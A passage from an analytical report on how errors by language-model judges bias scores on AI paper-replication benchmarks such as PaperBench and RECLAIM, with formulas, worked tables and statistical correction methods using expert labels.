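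Changing the judge's instructions costs almost nothing, but the effect is hard to predict. In RuVerBench, an instruction to pass only requirements that the agent had explicitly and completely met raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A team that switches to a cheaper judge therefore can't assume the old prompt still works, and needs some expert labels to check it.

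### Small judges and the role of the official answer

Using a smaller model would save the most money, provided it grades as well as a large one. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, argues that it does when given a good marking standard. In the study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers three times.

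Changing the reasoning effort of the model that wrote the answers moved the marks by up to 0.143 of full marks, while changing the judge's effort moved them by at most 0.006. The intraclass correlation between the two cheapest judges was 0.913, compared with 0.813 between the two most expensive, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high effort.

Lin then removed parts of the marking standard for 12 of the questions. When the judge had the official answer but not the detailed criteria, agreement was about the same as with both (0.888 against 0.880). When it had neither, agreement fell to 0.628, marks rose by 7.4% of full marks, and the judge's reasoning effort began to matter.

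There is good reason to doubt that this carries over to codebases. PaperBench's judge gets the paper and detailed criteria but no reference code, so it usually has to work out what a correct implementation looks like. Lin did not test detailed criteria without an official answer on the same questions. The closest cases are three essay questions that had detailed criteria but no official answer, and the judges gave all six writers nearly the same marks on them. Some PaperBench leaves are specific enough to serve as an answer, such as the one that spells out how to sort rewards into 32 bins, but others only name a component that the code should include.

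The exam answers were also short, at a few hundred characters each, and no human marked them, so judges that agree closely could be making the same errors. Lin lists the lack of human markers as a limitation and leaves open how small a judge can be.

The evidence on code depends on how much the judge has to read. Scale Labs reports that a lightweight model grades code patches nearly as well as a frontier model once a strong model has written the rubric, but a patch is a small change to existing code. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics*, GPT-5.4 judged a patch for a median of $0.0052. OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed that model at $2.50 per million input tokens in June 2026, so at that price the judge can't have read much more than 2,000 tokens, about a sixtieth of what SimpleJudge reads per leaf.

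The size of the judge matters more when the material is longer. On RuVerBench's research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7 and the small Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1. On the much longer coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and Qwen3.5-9B only 71.6. Human annotators averaged 94.5 on the reports and 90.5 on the coding records, measured against the final labels. JudgeEval also showed a large gap between GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini with the same rubrics. A small judge's accuracy on replications is therefore uncertain until someone tests it against expert labels.

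Several cheap judges together may do better than one, and the voting rule determines how strict they are. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had three cheap models grade 435 proofs without the official marking schemes, for $2.74 in total. Requiring a majority to pass a proof gave a precision of 0.786 and a recall of 0.819, while requiring all three raised precision to 0.887 and lowered recall to 0.585. The experts passed 21.6% of the proofs, and these figures imply that the majority rule passed about 22.5% and the unanimous rule about 14%. The unanimous rule would therefore lower scores on a benchmark, although its passes are more trustworthy.

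### What a judge that explores files might cost

An agentic judge can be much cheaper or more expensive than SimpleJudge, depending on how many sessions it needs. RECLAIM's auditor returns one verdict per session, whereas a PaperBench attempt needs hundreds of marks. Asking an agentic judge for all those marks in one session would risk the overload that Akinwande and colleagues measured.

The agent in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics* gives a rough idea of what one agentic grading session would cost, because it also explores a repository and reads files as needed. If an agentic judge spent as much on each PaperBench leaf as that agent spent on each rubric, grading an average paper would cost about $104 with caching and $480 without. The first figure is in the same range as SimpleJudge's cost in 2025, and the second is more than the $400 it cost to run the replication agent. Replication attempts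 may take longer to explore than the repositories in that study, and a judge that reruns experiments would also need a GPU.

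## How judge errors change the published score

Every published score contains some of the judge's mistakes, even when the grading was expensive. If we know how often a judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails requirements, we can calculate how far and in which direction its mistakes move an agent's score.

### The expected score

Let s be the score that experts would give an attempt, t the judge's true-pass rate and f its false-pass rate. The met requirements carry a share s of the total weight, and the judge passes a share t of them. The unmet requirements carry the remaining 1 − s, and the judge passes a share f of those. The judge's expected score is therefore

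expected score = t × s + f × (1 − s) = f + (t − f) × s

This is a standard equation for imperfect tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. The equation assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the weights. If a judge errs most often on heavily weighted requirements, such as those for a paper's core method, t and f have to be calculated with each requirement counted by its weight.

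JudgeEval, where o3-mini had an average recall of 0.83, gives a rough idea of t and f. If Starace and colleagues averaged recall over met and unmet requirements, as their tables suggest, 0.83 is the midpoint between t and 1 − f. A judge with the same error rate on met and unmet requirements would then have a t of 0.83 and an f of 0.17. The table compares this judge with one that has the same t but wrongly passes only 2% of unmet requirements.

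| True score | Expected score if f = 0.17 | Expected score if f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 30.2% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 69.8% | 66.8% |
| 100% | 83.0% | 83.0% |

An agent with a true score of 20% would get about 30% from the lenient judge and 18% from the strict one. Low scores tend to come out too high because most requirements are unmet, so the judge has many chances to pass one wrongly and few to fail one wrongly. High scores come out too low for the opposite reason. The two kinds of error cancel where the expected score equals the true one:

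break-even score = f ÷ (1 − t + f)

A judge inflates scores below its break-even score and deflates scores above it. The break-even score is 50% for the lenient judge and 10.5% for the strict one.

The average recall determines t − f, which is 0.66 here, but not f itself. The earlier reconstruction of o3-mini's JudgeEval results is consistent with f between 10% and 21%. Across that range, a true score of 20% would produce a judged score between 23% and 34%.

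### What PaperBench's own scores rule out

The scores for Execution leaves already suggested that o3-mini wrongly passes fewer requirements on real attempts than on JudgeEval. Total scores put a stricter limit on its false-pass rate, f. As long as t is higher than f, which is true of any useful judge, the expected score is at least f. The agent built on o3-mini scored only 2.6% over 60 attempts, so f was at most about 2.6% on those attempts. Five of the six models in the main experiment scored below 17%.

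Automatic zeros for missing scripts and disqualified runs explain part of this. The judge cannot wrongly pass a leaf that a rule has already failed, so the 2.6% limit applies to the whole grading process, and the judge's own rate of wrong passes on the leaves it assessed could be higher. None of the 10 disqualified runs belonged to the o3-mini agent, but Starace and colleagues don't report how many attempts lacked a script.

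Code Development leaves are a cleaner check because the rule about missing scripts doesn't affect them. The o3-mini agent earned 5.1% of the credit on these leaves, so the judge wrongly passed at most about 5% of the unmet ones. On JudgeEval, the same judge had an F1 of 0.72 on Code Development, which would correspond to a false-pass rate of roughly 28% if it made both kinds of error equally often.

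The scores of individual attempts support the same conclusion. Fourteen of the 60 attempts scored 0.000, including one for a paper whose rubric has 55 Code Development leaves. A judge that passed 17% of unmet leaves at random would fail all 55 only about once in 28,000 attempts. The agent had probably written little or no code in these attempts.

A false-pass rate depends on both the judge and the attempts it grades, so we can't apply the rate from JudgeEval to an agent. We also can't apply the low rate for the o3-mini agent to a better agent, because an agent that writes more code also writes more code that looks right but isn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 35.4% on Code Development leaves, so we know only that the judge's false-pass rate there was no higher than 35.4%. If the judge passed 83% of correct leaves, Sonnet's true score on these leaves would be 39% with a false-pass rate of 5%,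 and 28% with a rate of 17%. That difference would change the full benchmark score by about six points, since Code Development seems to carry a little under 60% of the weight.

The expected score also can't exceed t, so the 93.0 on Qwen's model card implies that the judge passed at least about 93% of the requirements that the attempts met. That is well above the 83% we would assume for o3-mini based on JudgeEval, which is another reason not to compare Qwen's scores with the original ones.

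### Why F1 doesn't settle the question

RECLAIM shows how much an F1 score leaves open. Its auditor judged 73 attempts to be reproductions, and its "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 of 0.82 against blind human grades. For a single class, F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × (attempts that both passed) ÷ (attempts the judge passed + attempts the experts passed)

The number that both passed can't be larger than either total, which limits how many reproductions the human graders can have found.

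| | Fewest human passes | Equal totals | Most human passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the graders | 51 | 73 | 105 |
| Passed by both | 51 | 60 | 73 |
| Wrong passes by the auditor | 22 | 13 | 0 |
| Wrong fails by the auditor | 0 | 13 | 32 |
| True-pass rate | 100% | 82% | 70% |
| False-pass rate | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Reproduction rate according to the graders | 13% | 18% | 26% |

All three columns have an F1 of 0.82, so the published reproduction rate of 18% could be exactly right, or the graders could have found a rate as low as 13% or as high as 26%. The range from about 51 to about 105 will remain until Salunkhe and colleagues publish either the four counts or both the true-pass and false-pass rates.

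### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A PaperBench score combines hundreds of marks, and random errors in so many marks largely cancel. If the judge's errors are independent of one another and all N leaves have equal weight, the standard deviation of the score around its expected value is

√[(s × t × (1 − t) + (1 − s) × f × (1 − f)) ÷ N]

With a t of 0.83 and an f of 0.17, the random error in the score is 1.8 percentage points for an average paper with 416 leaves, and about 0.6 points when averaged over the benchmark's 20 papers. Unequal weights would raise both figures somewhat. Such a judge would give an agent with a true score of 20% about 30.2%, give or take 0.6 points. Adding more leaves would bring the result closer to 30.2%, not to the true score.

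Errors with a common cause don't cancel in this way. Many leaves in a rubric depend on the same function or the same part of a log, so one misreading can produce dozens of wrong marks. The rubric for the paper on physics equations has 1,815 Execution leaves, and a judge that misunderstands how the agent logs its runs could get a large share of them wrong together. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then N marks contain only as much information as

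N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent marks. Even with a ρ of just 0.05, an average rubric of 416 leaves is equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the standard deviation rises from 1.8 to 8.6 points. Nobody has published the value of ρ for PaperBench's leaves.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured a related correlation on other tasks. They tested whether a judge repeats its mistakes when it grades the same item several times, using 419 deliberately difficult comparisons in which the judge chose the better of two answers. On a scale from 0 (independent mistakes) to 1 (identical mistakes), the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions of a majority vote's accuracy had a median error of 7.8 points when they assumed independent errors and 0.8 points when they accounted for the correlation.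 Repeated grading therefore removes little of the bias here too.

Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, a specialised model for grading decisions. In 83 cases, Jev was confident but disagreed with the reference label. The median verdict of three language models matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. Some of the labels may be wrong, since a labelling mistake would also make all the models disagree with the reference. But if the labels are right, a panel of these judges would have repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the same problem in fact-checking, where several judges can accept the same false claim. When the risk of a shared error is high, it checks the claim against evidence even if the panel agrees.

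### What the published margins of error cover

Starace and colleagues report a standard error with each score, such as 21.0 ± 0.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It measures how much the average score varies between three runs of the benchmark. That variation includes the judge's random errors, because the judge graded each run separately, but not any bias that affects all three runs equally. If the judge added eight points to every run, the standard error would still be 0.8.

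The published margin of 0.8 points for Claude's score is also too narrow. Claude's per-paper scores in the appendix average 18.2%, 21.7% and 19.6% for the three runs, which gives a standard error of 1.0. The published 0.8 appears to come from dividing by three, the number of runs, instead of two when computing the variance. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread, so a 95% confidence interval would be about ±4.4 points. The mean of the three averages is 19.8%, but the published score is 21.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The scores for o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 do match their per-paper results.

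The standard error treats the 20 papers as fixed. That is appropriate for comparing agents on PaperBench, but not for estimating how well an agent replicates ML papers in general. Claude's average score per paper ranges from 5.4% to 41.4%. If we treat the papers as a random sample from a larger population, the standard error rises to about 2.0 points.

RECLAIM has no repeated runs, so Salunkhe and colleagues call their rates point estimates and don't rank agents that are close together within a group of papers. With 100 papers per agent, chance alone makes the difference between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 27 reproductions and Muse Spark 1.2's 23 uncertain by about 12 papers in either direction. That uncertainty doesn't include errors by the auditor.

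### When the bias cancels in a comparison

If the judge has the same t and f for two agents, the term f drops out when we subtract one score from the other:

expected gap = (t − f) × true gap

On average, the agents still rank in the right order, but the gaps between their scores shrink. With a t of 0.83 and an f of 0.17, a true gap of 10 points becomes 6.6. Relative differences shrink even more. Agents with true scores of 20% and 10% have expected scores of 30.2% and 23.6%, so the better agent's score is only 28% higher instead of double.

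Judge errors can rank agents in the wrong order when the error rates differ between agents. Suppose agent A writes tidy, plausible code even for methods it has misunderstood, and the judge wrongly passes 15% of its unmet requirements. Agent B leaves out what it can't implement, and the judge wrongly passes 5%. If the judge correctly passes 83% of met requirements for both agents, and both have a true score of 20%, A gets 28.6% and B gets 20.6%. B would need a true score above 30% to overtake A. More papers or runs wouldn't correct the ranking, because the judge would still wrongly pass more of A's unmet requirements.

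Comparisons with people carry the same risk. Starace and colleagues had people who held or were pursuing ML PhDs replicate some of the papers. On three papers, the people scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work and o1 scored 26.6%. The table shows what the true scores would be if the judge had the same error rates for both.

| | People | o1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 41.4% | 26.6% | 14.8 |
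| True score if t = 0.83 and f = 0.17 | 37.0% | 14.5% | 22.4 |
| True score if t = 0.83 and f = 0.02 | 48.6% | 30.4% | 18.3 |

If the judge had the same error rates for people and o1, the people's real lead would be larger than the published one. The lead would disappear only if the judge were far more lenient with people. If it wrongly passed 2% of o1's unmet requirements, for example, it would have to wrongly pass about 23% of the people's. A difference that large seems unlikely, so judge error probably doesn't overturn the finding that people did better on these papers.

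The size of the lead is less certain, for a reason unrelated to the judge. The human score is the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's seems to be an average over three runs. Choosing the best attempt raises a score even if all the attempts are equally good, because it picks whichever one got the highest marks by chance.

The people scored 72.4% on Code Development leaves, which is above the break-even point for both judges in the earlier table. A judge with a t of 0.83 and an f of 0.17 would have underrated their code, which would have a true score of 84%. The same judge would have overrated Claude's code, which scored 35.4% on these leaves over all 20 papers and would have a true score of 28%.

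Bias matters most when a developer compares a score with a fixed standard, because there is no second score with the same bias to cancel it. Starace and colleagues suggest that companies could use PaperBench to measure model autonomy under the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a framework set a limit of 25%, an agent with a true score of 20% would exceed it under the lenient judge but not under the strict one.

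### Correcting a score with a small expert sample

Experts can't grade every attempt, but they can estimate the judge's bias by grading a random sample. Suppose a judge has graded 8,000 equally weighted leaves for one agent and passed 2,400, or 30%. Experts then grade a random 200 of the 8,000.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Expert: not met | 21 | 129 | 150 |
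| **Total** | 63 | 137 | 200 |

In the sample, t is 42 ÷ 50 = 0.84 and f is 21 ÷ 150 = 0.14. Rogan and Gladen proposed a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the equation for the expected score backwards:

corrected score = (judge's score − f) ÷ (t − f) = (0.30 − 0.14) ÷ (0.84 − 0.14) = 22.9%

Prediction-powered inference, a more recent method, adds the experts' pass rate on the sample to the judge's score and subtracts the judge's pass rate on the sample. The experts passed 25% of the sample and the judge 31.5%, so the corrected score is 30% + 25% − 31.5% = 23.5%. A third method uses the sample to estimate how often a requirement is met when the judge passes it and when the judge fails it. Experts agreed with 42 of the judge's 63 passes and passed 8 of its 137 fails, so the corrected score is 0.30 × 42 ÷ 63 + 0.70 × 8 ÷ 137 = 24.1%.

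| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 8,000 leaves | 30.0% | 29% to 31% |
| Experts alone, 200 leaves | 25.0% | 19% to 31% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 22.9% | 15% to 30% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 23.5% | 18% to 29% |
| Correction by the judge's marks | 24.1% | 20% to 29% |

The judge's own interval is by far the narrowest, but it reflects only chance, not bias. The last two methods are more precise than the experts alone because they also use the judge's marks on the other leaves. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than the experts' average, even though it uses the same 200 labels plus 8,000 extra marks. These intervals are calculated as if the leaves were independent, and would be wider if they accounted for errors that cluster within an attempt.

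Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than expert labels alone, for the same number of labels. If a judge errs equally often in both directions, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to ever be better. At 90% accuracy, the correction is better only for true scores between 17% and 83%. At 83% accuracy, which o3-mini had on JudgeEval, it would never be better.

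They also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes for a tenth of the comparisons, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough on this task to improve on using experts alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

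### Labels from other attempts

Expert labels are expensive, so a team might want to reuse an existing set such as JudgeEval for every new agent, but the corrected score then depends heavily on the method. Suppose the existing set has 100 met and 100 unmet leaves and the judge has the same t and f as before, 0.84 and 0.14. The judge passes 98 of the 200 and the experts pass 100, so prediction-powered inference would raise the agent's 30% to 31%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 22.9%, because it uses only t and f and doesn't depend on how many leaves in the labelled set are met. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues where the share of correct answers differed between the labelled set and the test set, their method stayed unbiased and the others did not.

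However, the correction requires t and f to be the same on both sets, and PaperBench's results show that they aren't. If we use a t of 0.83 and an f of 0.17 to correct the o3-mini agent's 2.6%, we get

(0.026 − 0.17) ÷ (0.83 − 0.17) = −22%

The impossible result at least reveals the mistake. For an agent that scores 30%, the same mistake would produce a believable number.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of labels to correct the scores of several models. The correction divides by t − f, so it magnifies any mismatch between the labelled attempts and the new ones, and more so for weaker judges. If an agent's true score is 20% and f is five points lower on its attempts than in the labelled set, the corrected score would be 14% with o3-mini as the judge, 11% with GPT-4o and 0% with GPT-4o-mini, assuming each judge errs equally often in both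 directions on JudgeEval. A shared correction also can't fix a wrong ranking, because it applies the same formula to every agent and so keeps them in the same order.

A sound correction therefore needs expert labels for the agent's own attempts. Starace and colleagues set an upper limit of 15 minutes per leaf and assume a rate of $100 an hour, so 200 labels would take up to 50 hours and cost up to $5,000, compared with $3,960 to grade 60 attempts with o3-mini. With prediction-powered inference, 200 labels would leave a margin of error of about five points. Reducing it to three points would take about 620 labels and up to 155 hours. Grading all 60 attempts by hand would take 720 hours even at the low estimate of 12 hours each. The time to read the papers is extra.

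Researchers need fewer of these labels if they can choose which leaves to label. Lee and colleagues show that when scores are low, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs more labels on unmet requirements, because f then causes most of the uncertainty. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, the best split is about 2.3 unmet requirements for every met one when the judge's score is 30%, and 19 for every met one when it is 5%. Researchers can easily choose this split from an existing set of labels, but for new attempts they don't know which requirements are met until an expert has graded them.

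### What a benchmark should report

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a corrected score with an interval that accounts for the limited number of both test items and expert labels. Yang and colleagues list other details that readers need to interpret a judge's score, including how many items the judge graded, how many of its answers the software could read, and what happened to the rest. For votes among several judges, the list also includes the number of votes and the correlation between the judges' errors.

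The request about unreadable answers comes from a problem in their own study. When two judges debated before deciding, accuracy rose by up to 32 points compared with the first round. But the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and the researchers hadn't saved the judges' original answers, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate rather than this default. PaperBench could have a similar problem when GPT-4o extracts SimpleJudge's marks, and Starace and colleagues don't report how often an answer had no valid score.

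The most useful addition to a replication benchmark would be the four counts from the table of expert and judge marks, reported separately for each type of requirement and for each agent. RECLAIM could provide these counts without further grading. Salunkhe and colleagues could also publish the human reproduction rate for each agent beside the auditor's. That would replace the range of 51 to 105 with a single number, though it would still include the graders' mistakes.
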